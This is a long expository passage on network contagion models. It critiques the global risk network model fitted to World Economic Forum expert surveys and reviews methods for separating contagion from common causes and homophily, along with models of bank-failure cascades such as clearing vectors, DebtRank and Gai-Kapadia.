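The model's best-known finding is its list of the most dangerous risks, with severe income disparity first. If the risks were not linked, ranking them by time spent active would exactly reproduce the experts' ranking by likelihood, so the links can explain only departures from that ranking. Among the five most contagious risks, only the fifth departs from it.

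Small changes in a score have large effects. A risk with a score of 4 and seven active neighbours is active 68 percent of the time. If its score falls to 3.7, a 10 percent cut on the rescaled range from 0 to 1, it is active 41 percent of the time. Differences of opinion among the experts could therefore reorder the list. In the 2013 survey, for instance, respondents who specialised in economics rated income disparity as less likely than other respondents did.

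Niu and colleagues tested this sensitivity in 2018 by making 10 percent cuts to the scores and to the recorded activity. Cutting one risk's score noticeably changed its long-run activity, but cutting all the scores together changed little, because the refitted α, β and γ compensated. Cutting one risk's recorded activity had little effect on that risk, while cutting every risk's recorded activity had a large effect. So if one risk's own history contradicts its score, the model's result for that risk depends mostly on the score.

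The symmetric links also make the rankings harder to interpret. Szymanski and colleagues remarked that the most contagious risks were, "not surprisingly", also the most persistent, since a risk that can activate many others can also be activated by them. The model therefore can't show whether reducing income disparity would prevent other crises or preventing them would reduce income disparity.

### Deciding when a risk was active

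The fit also depends on what the researchers counted as an active risk. The 2015 paper names their sources but doesn't list the rules they used. Niu and colleagues gave many of the rules in 2018, when they extended and partly relabelled the same record.

| Risk | Active when |
|---|---|
| State collapse or crisis | a coup or coup attempt took place |
| Severe income disparity | the richest 1% of Americans had over 20% of total income |
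| Inflation | it was above 2% in major economies such as the US and the EU |
| US housing bubble burst | the average new house cost over $280,000 |
| Rising greenhouse gas emissions | the Annual Greenhouse Gas Index was above 1.2 |
| Pervasive entrenched corruption | at least one country scored below 10% on a corruption index |
| Extreme weather events | the Atlantic or Pacific hurricane season was under way |

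Some of these rules measure something different from the risk that the experts rated. The 2013 survey described a critical fragile state as one of high economic and geopolitical importance, but a failed coup in any country would activate that risk. The greenhouse gas index tracks the warming effect of gases that have built up in the air. It would keep rising for years even if emissions were falling, so this risk, once active, has almost no chance of recovering. Few people would call an inflation rate of 2 percent unmanageable, since it is roughly what central banks aim for.

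Dating wars required more judgement. Niu and colleagues counted the "War on Terror" as an interstate conflict from the September 2001 attacks until 2007, when the British government stopped using the phrase, although they noted that the fighting continued. They started "Cold War II" with the crisis in Ukraine in 2013. Other researchers could reasonably choose different dates or leave out "Cold War II", and each such choice adds or removes an activation in a record that has few of them.

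The rules can also link risks by definition. Niu and colleagues used the yearly number of conflicts over water to indicate a water crisis, and thought that wars in the Middle East had probably caused the peak in 2012 to 2014. They counted the failure to resolve wars as a failure of global governance, and noted that this category is nearly the same as interstate conflict. If a war breaks out and the researchers record a failure of governance some months later, this counts as possible contagion in the model, even though both records may describe the same event.

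For corruption, deforestation and greenhouse gases, Niu and colleagues applied one yearly figure to all 12 months. The 7,800 data points therefore contain much less information than 7,800 separate measurements would, and risks measured yearly can change state only in January.

### What it means for a category to recover

A category such as terrorism or state collapse is active as long as any event in it is under way, so how long it stays active depends on how often events happen. Suppose every coup lasts one month and coups occur at random. With an average of 0.3 coups a month worldwide, the category is active 26 percent of the time, in spells of 1.3 months on average. With three a month, it is active 95 percent of the time, and the average spell lasts 20 months. This lends some support to the model's assumption that more likely risks last longer.

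If contagion from neighbouring risks sets off coups, it should do so even when another coup is already under way, so it should prolong active spells as well as start them. Risks with mostly inactive neighbours should then recover sooner. Szymanski and colleagues found no effect of neighbours on recovery, which is some evidence against this kind of contagion, although the record may contain too few recoveries to reveal the effect.

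Constant recovery rates suit some categories much better than others. For a risk with a score of 3, the model predicts that 8.5 percent of spells end after the first month and that about a third last longer than a year. Coups fit badly because most were over within a month, as Niu and colleagues noted. Hurricane seasons fit even worse, because the model treats each start and end as random, while in their record the season starts every May and ends every December.

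Szymanski and colleagues suggested separate rules for chronic and sporadic risks. These would help with slow conditions such as greenhouse gas emissions, but seasonal risks would also need rules that depend on the time of year.

### Tests on simulated histories

Because real data were so scarce, Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated house fires. They built each city from blocks of 4 large, 8 medium and 16 small houses. The small houses stood closest together and were the most likely to catch fire from a neighbour. For a city of 56 houses, they simulated 50 records of each length, from 100 to 6,400 time steps, and estimated the rates from each record.

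Over 6,400 steps, the method's estimates of α averaged 0.00799, close to the true value of 0.008. Individual estimates were typically off by 7 percent for α and 3 percent for β. Bigger cities and more frequent fires gave better estimates because both add events to the record. The global record covers 156 months. Errors shrink with the square root of the record's length, so 156 steps in the same city would give typical errors of about 42 percent for α and 20 percent for β.

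Lin and colleagues then applied the method to the global risk network. Treating the values fitted to the historical record as true, they simulated alternative histories of 10 to 80 years and refitted the model to 125 histories of each length. To measure the error in the predicted number of activations, they excluded the 39 histories with the largest errors and reported the range of errors in the other 86. Niu and colleagues used a similar procedure on the networks of 2013 to 2017, excluding the worst third. Among the rest, the largest error was between 12.5 and 20 percent for activation, depending on the year, and between 7 and 12 percent for recovery.

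After removing the worst third of the simulated histories, Niu and colleagues called the resulting error a bound and concluded that they had enough data to support their findings. But the third they removed had larger errors. Their method is a legitimate way to find a typical error, because about two-thirds of the values in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range covering 95 percent of them would be about twice as wide, or up to 40 percent for activation.

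The activation figure also combines α and β, whose errors tend to offset each other, so the data constrain the combination much more tightly than either parameter alone. If the total rate of activation is off by 20 percent, the share due to contagion could be off by far more, and that share distinguishes the network from a list of separate risks.

These tests also assume that the model is true. They show that 13 years of data would be enough to estimate CARP's rates roughly if global risks behaved as the model describes. If a shared shock or a flawed definition produced the activations, the same procedure would still return values for α and β, and simulations using them would still look consistent. Halving the error would require a 52-year record, and the Forum's list of risks has changed greatly in about five years.

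### The most extreme month

To argue further for the links, Niu and colleagues ran the 2013 model 100 times with links and 100 times without, and compared the number of active risks each month with the historical number. The most extreme month in the record was 1.82 standard deviations from the average of the runs with links, and 2.67 from the average of those without. On a bell curve, the chance of a value at least that high is 3.4 percent in the first case and 0.38 percent in the second. They concluded that the model without links matched the record poorly.

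The 0.38 percent is the chance for a single month chosen in advance, but the researchers picked the most extreme of 156. If the months were independent, the chance of at least one being that high would be 1 − 0.9962^156, or 45 percent. Including months equally far below the average raises the chance to 70 percent. By this calculation, the result for the model without links is not unusual. The network model's result would be unusual, because about five of 156 independent months should have been at least 1.82 standard deviations above that model's average.

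But the months are far from independent. Many risks stay active for a year or more, so the number of active risks usually changes little from one month to the next. If the 156 months carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, the chance of a month as high as the extreme one is about 5 percent without links and 36 percent with them. Because of this dependence, the extreme month is still some evidence for links, though much weaker evidence than the 0.38 percent figure suggests. Niu and colleagues could have settled this by counting how many of their simulated histories contained a month that extreme.

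Much of the network model's advantage here comes from its wider spread. In the long-run simulations of Szymanski and colleagues, the number of active risks has a standard deviation of 3.71 with links and 2.69 without. If those values also apply to the 13 years, the extreme month was almost as far from the average with links (6.8 risks) as without (7.2). Any model in which risks tend to be active together has a wider spread, even one with a shared shock and no contagion.

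### The model's record since publication

All this evidence comes from the years used to fit the model. A stricter test would be to predict events that had not yet happened, and the COVID-19 pandemic looks like an obvious failure. In the 2018 study, infectious disease had a steady, low level of long-run activity in the networks up to 2017. According to the blog post *The World Economic Forum's Mediocre Record at Predicting Global Risks* (2023), the experts in the 2013 report also gave "Vulnerability to pandemics" a below-average likelihood for the following ten years.

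A single pandemic isn't enough to show that a low probability was wrong, however, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. It also isn't clear that the model was wrong. Niu and colleagues had counted SARS, H1N1 flu and Ebola as earlier activations of the same risk, and observed that a new disease appeared every few years. In an on-off model, COVID-19 is the next activation. The model has the same state for SARS, which killed about 800 people, and COVID-19, which killed millions, so it could not have predicted the pandemic's scale.

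The pandemic could also have tested whether the links carry contagion. If they do, the risks linked to infectious disease should have become active unusually often after early 2020. The researchers instead used the pandemic to study control.

Niu and colleagues judged governments' policies fairly favourably in their 2020 preprint. In the published version, *Heuristic assessment of choices for risk network control* (2021), Brissette, Niu and colleagues instead reported that controlling the same seven risks cost more than controlling the average random set. They now stressed that their choice of the seven was subjective and might not represent what governments really did.

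The preprint used the 2017 network, while the published version describes its network as the Forum's from 2020. Both report the same average number of links, 18.27, and the same standard deviation, so it is unclear how much the network changed. Either way, the conclusion about pandemic policy was not robust enough for a government to use.

Both versions also say that experts need to revise the network regularly, because new risks appear and old ones change. The preprint calls for yearly revisions. Revising the network keeps the model up to date but makes it harder to test. If researchers replace the network every year, they can fairly judge each network only on the year that follows, and few risks change state in a year.

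Nobody seems to have published a score for the model's forecasts. *Long-term Failure Prediction based on an ARP Model of Global Risk Network*, a conference talk by Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, presented predicted numbers of activations over various periods, but its summary doesn't compare them with actual events. In 2018, Niu and colleagues extended their simulations 12 months past the end of their data and compared them only with other simulations. By then they had also collected real events for 2013 to 2016, but they used these to refit the model instead of testing the version fitted to 2000 to 2012.

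The Forum's surveys have not been systematically scored either, and the Forum denies that they are forecasts. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) states in its preface that it "does not offer predictions". The Forum gave a similar answer to the complaint that nobody at its 2014 meeting in Davos had predicted the Ebola epidemic, the rise of Islamic State or the crisis in Ukraine. Yet experts who rate how likely a risk is to happen within ten years are making a forecast, and the model uses their ratings as forecasts.

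Defenders and critics of the Forum have mostly relied on selected examples. The World Economic Forum's *Does Davos always get things wrong?* (2017) recalls early warnings about inequality and a backlash against globalisation, while the critical blog post points to the pandemic. Neither counts the hits and misses together. The 2017 article also quotes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing expert forecasts, as saying that experts would be "very hard-pressed to beat a simple extrapolation algorithm".

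Extrapolation would be hard for the global risk network to beat too, since a forecast that every risk will stay as it is will be right in most months. The ten years that the experts rated in 2013 are now over, so a fair test is possible. Researchers who had not seen the forecasts could record which risks were active after 2012, using rules fixed in advance. They could then compare the frozen network model with the disconnected model and with plain extrapolation.

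The first two models predict long-run averages of 13.8 active risks with links and 10.75 without. But ten years might not be enough to decide between them, because in either model the number of active risks changes slowly and often differs from its average by three.

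## Telling contagion from a common cause

Even if the network model did better on such a test, the result would show only that linked risks tend to be active together. Two linked nodes can fail close together because of contagion, because of a common cause, or because they were similar to begin with, which led them to link and made both likely to fail anyway. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties *homophily*. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), homophily and shared environments are nearly ubiquitous in social networks.

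Suppose a regulator has one year's records for 400 pairs of banks that lend to each other. Both banks failed in 20 pairs, exactly one failed in 19, and neither failed in 361. If failures were independent, only about two pairs would have failed together. Each explanation in the table would produce this record. (The numbers are invented.)

| Explanation | What happened | Pairs failing together without the links |
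|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Each bank had a 5% chance of failing on its own, and half of these failures would bring down the partner | 1 |
| Common cause | Local slumps ruined both banks in 4.9% of pairs, and every other bank had a 2.6% chance of failing on its own | 20 |
| Likeness | In 11% of pairs both banks were badly run and each had a 68% chance of failing, while all other banks were safe | 20 |

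Cutting the links would prevent nearly all the joint failures if contagion caused them, and none otherwise. If local slumps caused them, the regulator should stop banks from depending on the same borrowers. If bad management did, the regulator should supervise the badly run banks. Records of another 400 pairs wouldn't help the regulator choose, because all three explanations predict the same proportions. Dates help only a little, because one failure can follow another by weeks without being its result. In a slump, the weaker bank usually fails first.

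Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under both of them. Restraining Joey makes Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's example influences him.

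### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski showed that the difficulty remains even when a researcher knows who belongs to which group and no hidden shock affects the group. In the model that Manski (1993) analysed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, each member's behaviour y depends on the group's average behaviour ȳ and on a characteristic z of the member's own:

y = bȳ + cz

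Here b is the strength of contagion and c is the direct effect of the characteristic. The equation omits random variation unrelated to either. Averaging over the group gives ȳ = bȳ + cz̄, so ȳ = cz̄/(1 − b) if b isn't 1.

For example, suppose a rise in the oil price adds 2 percentage points to unemployment in every country of a region. It may add all 2 points directly, with no contagion. Or it may add 1 point directly, with each country also picking up half of the average rise across the region, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 is 2. Data on such regions can't separate the two cases, but the difference matters for policy. A jobs programme that directly cuts unemployment by 1 point in every country would lower it by 1 point in total without contagion and by 2 points with it.

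Manski named this the *reflection problem*. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knows nothing about optics can't tell whether the image causes the person's movements, reflects them, or whether both are responding to something else.

Contagion can be told apart from a common cause if the direct cause affects some members of a group and not others. Suppose the oil price directly raises unemployment only in countries that import oil. With the same contagion as before, unemployment in the exporting countries then rises by 0.8 points in a region where 80 percent of countries are importers, and by 0.2 points where 20 percent are. Without contagion it doesn't rise at all. The regions need different shares of importers, because otherwise the rise among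 exporters would be the same everywhere, and a worldwide trend could also explain it. In a 1991 working paper, Manski stated the more general condition that the variables that define the groups and those that directly affect behaviour must be "moderately" related.

The problem is even worse when the researcher does not know the groups. If a researcher predicts each country's unemployment from its group's average alone, the estimated slope is always exactly 1, even if countries are grouped by the first letter of their names, because the average is calculated from those same countries' unemployment.

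Many spreading models avoid part of the reflection problem by predicting this month's failures from last month's failed neighbours. But the delay doesn't rule out a lasting common cause. *Leverage Dynamics in Product-Market Networks* (2026), a study of borrowing by connected firms, makes this point about its own use of earlier data. In the global risk network, a long world recession could activate one risk in March and another in June without the first causing the second.

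### Links between similar nodes

Shalizi and Thomas assume that a trait the researcher can't observe affects both which nodes form links and how they behave, and that any influence between nodes travels along the links. A neighbour's past behaviour is then evidence about the neighbour's hidden trait, and the link is evidence that the node shares it. The neighbour's past behaviour therefore helps predict the node's future behaviour even if there is no influence between them. Neither controlling for the node's own past behaviour nor assuming that all relationships between the variables are linear solves the problem.

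Suppose that half of all banks are badly run and have a 20 percent chance of getting into trouble each year, while the rest have a 2 percent chance. Each bank has one lending partner, which is of the same kind in nine cases out of ten, and there is no contagion. Among banks that had no trouble in the first year, those whose partner was in trouble that year have a 16 percent chance of trouble in the second, compared with 9 percent for the others. This is because a partner's trouble makes it more likely that the bank itself is badly run, and one good year is only weak evidence against that. Comparing healthy nodes with different numbers of failed neighbours can therefore suggest contagion where none exists.

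In 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that obesity appeared to spread between friends. To support this, they argued that if one person names another as a friend but not the reverse, the named friend should influence the namer more than the other way round, whereas a new fast food restaurant should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. People with similar hidden traits were more likely to know each other, and they preferred to name friends whose traits were close to average. The named friend still appeared to have more influence than the namer in about 77 percent of the simulations, compared with the half expected without a bias. Directed links, like those in the Forum's newer surveys, are therefore not enough to establish contagion.

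Contagion can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another of their simulations, people copied a random neighbour's choice, and most links joined people of the same social type. Choices soon became associated with social type, even though type had no effect on them. Similarly, a policy that spread by imitation among democracies could look like a product of democracy.

One solution is to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that affects either links or behaviour. In the banking example, reliable ratings of management would be enough. Researchers can also try to infer the trait from the pattern of links. *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data with Confounded Social Links* (2026) did this for village networks. The two estimated effects of villagers' adoption on other residents fell from 0.034 to 0.010 and from 0.051 to 0.028, and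 neither remained distinguishable from zero. The effects on the adopters themselves hardly changed. This correction works only for traits that detectably affect the pattern of links.

Another approach is to calculate how strong the likeness would have to be to explain the whole pattern. In the banking example, trouble was about 1.7 times as common among banks with a troubled partner. If likeness could inflate this ratio by a factor of at most 1.2, contagion would have to account for a ratio of at least 1.7/1.2, or about 1.4. If likeness could double the ratio, there might be no contagion. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, applied this reasoning to two votes on a bank rescue in the US House of Representatives. The House rejected the rescue in September 2008 and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members had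 switched to yes. The apparent contagion between connected members remained when the analysis allowed for mild hidden likeness, but not when it allowed for moderate likeness. The analysis allows only for likeness in fixed traits, so a hidden influence that changed between the votes could weaken the evidence further.

Shalizi and Thomas also suggested a test that ignores the links. A researcher would repeatedly split the nodes into random halves and test whether one half's past helps to predict the other half's future. They warned that this test might have very little power. It also seems unsuitable for global risks, because a lasting common cause would make each half's past help to predict the other's future even without contagion.

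### Correlations that rise in a crisis

Economists have often looked for contagion by checking whether stock markets move together more closely after a crash. In *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, Forbes and Rigobon (2002) showed that the correlation between two markets can rise simply because one has become more volatile.

Suppose that two markets each have a variance of 1 in calm times and a correlation of 0.4. If one is the source of the shared movements, it accounts for 0.4², or 0.16, of the other's variance, and local news accounts for the remaining 0.84. Now the source market's variance rises fivefold, but its movements affect the other market exactly as strongly as before. Its contribution rises to 5 × 0.16, or 0.80, while local news still contributes 0.84. The source now accounts for 0.80/1.64, or 49 percent, of the other market's variance, and the correlation is the square root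 of that, 0.70. In general,

measured correlation = ρ × √[(1 + δ)/(1 + δρ²)]

where ρ is the underlying correlation and δ is the relative increase in the source's variance, here 4.

Forbes and Rigobon used the formula in reverse to remove the effect of volatility. In the 1999 version of their paper, they examined the month after Hong Kong's market began to crash on 17 October 1997. Hong Kong's correlation with 15 of 27 other markets was significantly higher that month than over the whole period since January 1996, but after the correction only its correlation with Italy was significantly higher.

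The title can mislead, because Forbes and Rigobon counted only a strengthening of the links as contagion. They called a shock that travels from Hong Kong to Australia through ordinary trade "interdependence", although it is contagion in the sense that matters for spreading models. Their result is therefore compatible with crashes spreading, but it doesn't show that they do, since a correlation of 0.4 could come from a common cause.

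A single month of data also made the test weak. Belgium's corrected correlation with Hong Kong was 0.18 over the whole period and 0.37 during the crisis, but the standard errors imply that the crisis figure would have needed to reach about 0.57 for the rise to be significant.

The correction also assumes that no hidden shock affects both markets and that the second market doesn't affect the first. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledged this and mentioned preliminary work suggesting that these assumptions made little difference. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005) disagreed in *Some Contagion, some Interdependence*, arguing that the result depends on how much of Hong Kong's volatility was specific to Hong Kong. For plausible values, they found that links had strengthened for at least five of 17 countries.

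In the earlier example, if all the extra volatility came from local news that didn't affect the other market, the correlation should have fallen to 0.4/√5, or 0.18, instead of rising to 0.70. A measured correlation of 0.5 would then be a sign of stronger links, whereas under Forbes and Rigobon's assumptions it would be a sign of weaker ones.

In *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016), Rigobon admitted that his definition of contagion had changed over the years and called the line between contagion and spillover "tenuous". He also explained how changes in volatility can help measure the effects two markets have on each other. The four unknowns are the effect in each direction and the size of each market's own shocks, but one period of data provides only three numbers, the two variances and the covariance. A second period with different volatility adds three more numbers but only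 two more unknowns, the new shock sizes. With six of each, the effects can be calculated. Bua and Trecroci (2018), in *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, used this method to separate stock markets' exposure to common shocks from their exposure to country-specific ones. The method requires the links between markets to stay equally strong in both periods, so it can't also show whether a crisis strengthened them. Rigobon knew of no method that could both measure the links and test whether they had changed.

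### Designs that identify contagion

The most convincing studies begin with a shock that directly hits only some of the nodes. *Interbank Contagion at Work* (Iyer and Peydro, 2011) examines the sudden failure of a large Indian bank because of fraud. Banks that had lent more to the failed bank suffered larger withdrawals by depositors, especially if those banks were already weak, and links among the surviving banks spread the trouble further. A nationwide slump that caused withdrawals everywhere wouldn't explain why they were larger at banks with more money in the failed one. Studies of supply chains can use an earthquake in the same way, since it damages some factories and leaves their distant customers intact.

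Without such an event, researchers can look for smaller disturbances that directly affect only one node. *Leverage Dynamics in Product-Market Networks* first removes the effects of hidden common factors on firms' circumstances, allowing those effects to differ between firms. It then uses what is left to estimate how one firm's borrowing affects other firms' borrowing. The estimate depends on the assumption that no common influences remain.

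Researchers should also measure the links before the shock, because a crisis can change both the links and how people perceive them. Banks stop lending to partners they distrust, and people more readily see a connection between two things that have just gone wrong together. In the global risk network, experts named the links after nearly all the events in the record had happened. An expert who had seen a fiscal crisis follow a banking crisis might have linked the two for that reason, and the same sequence would then count as evidence for contagion along the link.

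Following money, goods or people from one node to the next gives more direct evidence. Rigobon compares this to finding a virus in a patient's blood instead of counting fevers, which pollution or the weather might also cause. He adds that economists usually can't run such a test, because they can't observe factors such as investors' beliefs and appetite for risk. Loans are easier to trace, and their size can also rule out contagion. In the earlier example from Haldane and May's model, a failed bank cost each of its ten lenders a tenth of their capital. If one of those lenders failed the same week, the loss on the loan alone couldn't explain the failure.

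Finally, researchers can compare real links with *placebo links*, which connect people or countries that should be just as alike but have no influence on each other. Shalizi and Thomas describe how Felix Elwert and Christakis did this in a study of wives and ex-wives. If a man's risk of dying rises after his wife's death, part of the reason may be that spouses are alike. An ex-wife may be just as similar to him, but her death should affect him much less. If his risk rises more after his wife's death than after his ex-wife's, the difference is probably a real effect. For countries, suppose that each trading partner in recession adds 0.005 to a country's monthly rate of falling into recession, and each similar country in recession that it doesn't trade with adds 0.003. Contagion through trade would then account for only about 0.002 of the 0.005.

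Placebo outcomes work in a similar way. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed in 2008 that the methods then in use could find apparent social effects on acne, headaches and even height. Statisticians call such checks *negative controls*. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) describes recent versions that, under further assumptions, can correct for hidden confounding as well as detect it.

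Testing the global risk network against COVID-19 would combine several of these designs. The 2017 survey recorded the links before the pandemic, so they could not be a product of hindsight. Researchers could compare the risks that experts had linked to infectious disease with equally likely risks that they had not. With only 30 risks and one pandemic, a modest effect would be hard to detect.

Governments often have to act before anyone has done such a study. Requiring banks to hold more capital helps them absorb losses, whether those come from a failed partner, a slump or bad management. Cutting links between banks helps only against contagion, and it can do harm if the real danger is a local slump, because a bank in trouble may then need to borrow from banks elsewhere.

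## The spread of bank failures, sovereign crises and supply shocks

Loans between banks suit a spreading model better than almost any other link in society, but the losses they pass on are hard to calculate. The amount bank A can pay may depend on what bank B pays it, which may depend on what A pays B.

### Settling debts among failing banks

Eisenberg and Noe (2001) solved this problem in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* with three rules from bankruptcy law. No bank pays out more than it has. A bank's owners get nothing until its creditors are paid in full. A bank that can't pay in full pays every creditor the same percentage of what it owes them. A *clearing vector* is a list of payments, one for each bank, that obeys all three rules.

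Suppose there are three banks, and bank A has just lost 42 on its outside assets, such as mortgages. (The numbers are invented.)

| Bank | Outside assets before | Outside assets after | Owes | Capital before | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 18 | 50 to B, 50 to C | 10 | 0 |
| B | 54 | 54 | 50 to A, 50 to C | 4 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | nothing | 110 | 82 |

The calculation of the payments starts by assuming that everyone pays in full. A then has 18 plus 50 from B, or 68, and owes 100, so it defaults. If A pays out its 68, B gets 34 of it and has 88, which is less than the 100 it owes, so B defaults too. A then pays 18 plus half of what B pays, and B pays 54 plus half of what A pays. The only solution is that A pays 60 and B pays 84. C gets 30 from A and 42 from B, or 72 instead of 100, and survives.

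Eisenberg and Noe proved that this procedure never takes more rounds than there are banks. A failed in the first round, which means it would have failed even if every other bank had paid its debts. B failed in a later round, and only because A had failed.

The clearing model redistributes losses without adding to them. The owners of A lost 10, those of B lost 4 and those of C lost 28, for a total equal to the original 42. In an epidemic, by contrast, a patient who infects someone else is no less ill afterwards. Adding up unpaid debts instead gives 56, because A fell 40 short and B fell 16 short. In a 1999 draft of the paper, Eisenberg and Noe warned that the total asset value of closely linked companies, such as Japanese banks, can be a highly misleading measure of a shock's economic effect.

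The same draft explains when there is only one clearing vector. Suppose two banks owe each other 1 and own nothing else. They could both pay in full, both pay half, or both pay nothing, and each outcome would be consistent. If either bank has even one cent of outside income, full payment is the only solution. Banks do have outside income in practice, so the model rules out a panic in which banks fail merely because everyone expects them to. Eisenberg and Noe thought this might change if bankruptcy itself had large fixed costs.

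According to the draft, the monetary authorities in Kuwait used a calculation equivalent to this method to untangle debts after the al-Manakh stock market crashed. *Meeting with Bloomberg LP* (Bleicher, 2010), a memo for the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, records that Bloomberg sent the regulator the draft after a discussion of systemic risk.

Two of the assumptions behind spreading models are easy to accept here, because the links carry real losses and the model calculates how much each bank pays instead of treating banks as simply failed or healthy. But everything in the model happens at a single moment, so no bank withdraws a loan early, sells assets in a hurry or stops lending because it has heard about A.

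### Rare collapses that spread to every bank

The clearing model shows what happens in one particular network. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) simulated 1,000 randomly linked banks to find out how often a single failure spreads. Each bank had capital of 4 and assets of 100, of which 20 were equal-sized loans to other banks. One randomly chosen bank then failed, and its lenders lost everything they had lent it.

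A bank with four debtors has lent each of them 5, so one default ruins it. A bank with eight debtors has lent each of them 2.5, so it can survive one default but not two. This makes the model a threshold cascade like Watts's, in which extra links can protect a bank as well as endanger it.

They ran 1,000 simulations for each average number of links and counted a crisis whenever more than 5 percent of banks failed. With three or four links per bank, about 80 percent of the initial failures led to a crisis. With more than eight, at most 5 in 1,000 did, but in each of those cases every bank failed. At an average of eight links, only about a tenth of banks have four or fewer debtors, so most failures don't spread. If a failure reaches enough of these weak banks, the others begin to lose two or three debtors each.

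In their paper, dated March 2008, six months before Lehman's bankruptcy, Gai and Kapadia warned that surviving large shocks in the past was no reliable guide to the future. They cited an estimate that real banks have about 15 links on average, which would put them in the range where crises are rare but spread through the whole system. Real networks are less regular than the random ones in their model. In *Solvency distress contagion risk*, Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021) also found that more links first raise and then lower the risk of contagion, but they concluded that the sparse, unequal networks typical of real banks are particularly prone to it.

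The assumption that lenders lose everything is severe. Gai and Kapadia defended it by arguing that nobody knows during a crisis how much a failed bank will eventually repay, so its lenders' own creditors are likely to assume the worst. When lenders in the model could recover part of their money, crises became less likely but the general pattern stayed the same.

They also added fire sales. Each failed bank sold all its outside assets, and the price fell by 10 percent once a tenth of the system's assets had been sold. By their formula, the price is down 5 percent after about 49 of the 1,000 banks have sold. Every surviving bank holds outside assets worth 80, so it loses 4, which is all its capital, and becomes insolvent even if it never lent to a failed bank. In the simulations, fire sales made crises larger and allowed them to occur over a wider range of networks. The difference was modest,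 mainly because lending losses alone had already brought down most banks.

### Distress that spreads before anyone defaults

In both of these models, a bank that loses nine-tenths of its capital does its lenders no harm, because it can still pay. In *DebtRank*, Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012) assumed instead that a bank harms its lenders in proportion to the share of its capital it has lost. For example, if a lender with capital of 20 has lent a bank 10, it could lose all 10 if the bank defaults. If the bank loses only half its capital, the lender loses half as much, or 5, which is a quarter of its own capital. The lender's loss then harms its own lenders in the same way. A bank's *DebtRank* is the share of the network's total economic value that its default would affect.

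The researchers applied DebtRank to data on the emergency loans that the US Federal Reserve made to banks around the world between 2008 and 2010, which peaked at about $1.2 trillion. They selected the 22 institutions that had borrowed more than $5 billion on average, then used DebtRank to measure how much damage each could do.

Early in the crisis, the default of one of the 22 institutions would have affected 8 percent of the network's value on average. At the peak, the average was 52 percent, and many institutions could each have affected more than 70 percent by defaulting, although none held more than about a tenth of the assets. A 10 percent shock to all 22 at once grew into a total loss of 22 to 65 percent, depending on the period. The correlation between DebtRank and assets was always below 0.4, so the institutions with the highest DebtRank were often not the largest.

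These numbers depend on guesses about the links between banks. The banks' debts to one another were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the banks' shareholdings in one another instead. They also had to decide how strongly distress would pass along each link, and assumed that in early 2008 every bank had enough capital to survive the default of at least five others. They advised caution because the real network was unknown. The shareholdings were those of late 2007, so the rise from 8 to 52 percent seems to come mainly from the fall in banks' market value, which left less capital to absorb losses. That is a real danger, but a regulator could have seen it from share prices alone.

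Another problem was that Battiston and colleagues let distress travel along each link only once, to stop it from circulating around loops forever. Suppose two banks have each lent the other an amount equal to half their capital, and the first loses 10 percent of its capital. The second then loses 5 percent, the first loses another 2.5 percent, and the original method stops there. If the losses keep passing back and forth, they add up to 13.3 percent of capital for the first bank and 6.7 percent for the second.

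Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, derived from banks' accounts a version that includes all the echoes, and confirmed that the original underestimates losses in some networks. They also found that the echoes fade when banks have lent one another little compared with their capital, but grow once lending passes a threshold. If each of the two banks in the example had lent the other more than its own capital, every echo would be larger than the one before until a bank failed. This threshold is the closest equivalent in models of bank lending to the epidemic threshold of the SIS model, although it depends on capital, which has no obvious counterpart in a disease.

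### How much the links add

This work shows that losses can spread between banks, but not how much the links between them increase losses on average. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013; final version published 2015) compares a network of banks with the same banks after removing every loan between them, keeping their capital and the outside shocks the same.

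In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a bank at the center of the network has outside assets of 150 and capital of 10. It owes 100 to depositors and other outsiders, and 10 to each of four smaller banks. Each small bank has capital of 5, so it fails if it recovers less than half of its loan. The example uses the clearing model, in which a failed bank's remaining assets go to its creditors. The central bank fails if it loses more than 10, but the smaller banks fail only if it loses more than 80, because until then it can repay at least half of what it owes.

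The size of the loss required depends heavily on what happens to a failed bank's assets, as the table shows. The last row applies Gai and Kapadia's assumption to the same five banks.

| When the central bank fails | Loss that brings down all five banks |
|---|---|
| Creditors share everything that is left | more than 80 |
| Each unit of unpaid debt destroys another half unit | about 57 |
| Creditors get nothing | more than 10 |

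All five banks can also fail from separate losses, if the central bank loses more than 10 and each of the others loses more than 5. If every bank is equally likely to lose any share of its outside assets, the probability of this is 61 percent, compared with 47 percent for contagion from a loss above 80 at the central bank. Such large losses are unrealistic. With a distribution close to the one behind international capital rules, in which large losses are rare, five separate failures are about 230 times as likely as contagion from the centre. Shocks that hit several banks together would make direct failures even more likely.

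Glasserman and Young then derived a limit on the average loss that the links can add:

extra loss, as a share of the original losses ≤ δ/(1 − β)

Here δ is the chance that a bank's own outside losses use up its capital, and β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other financial firms. If a bank falls short on its debts by 1 unit, other financial firms lose at most β and pass on at most β² to others. The total shortfall is therefore at most 1 + β + β² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − β).

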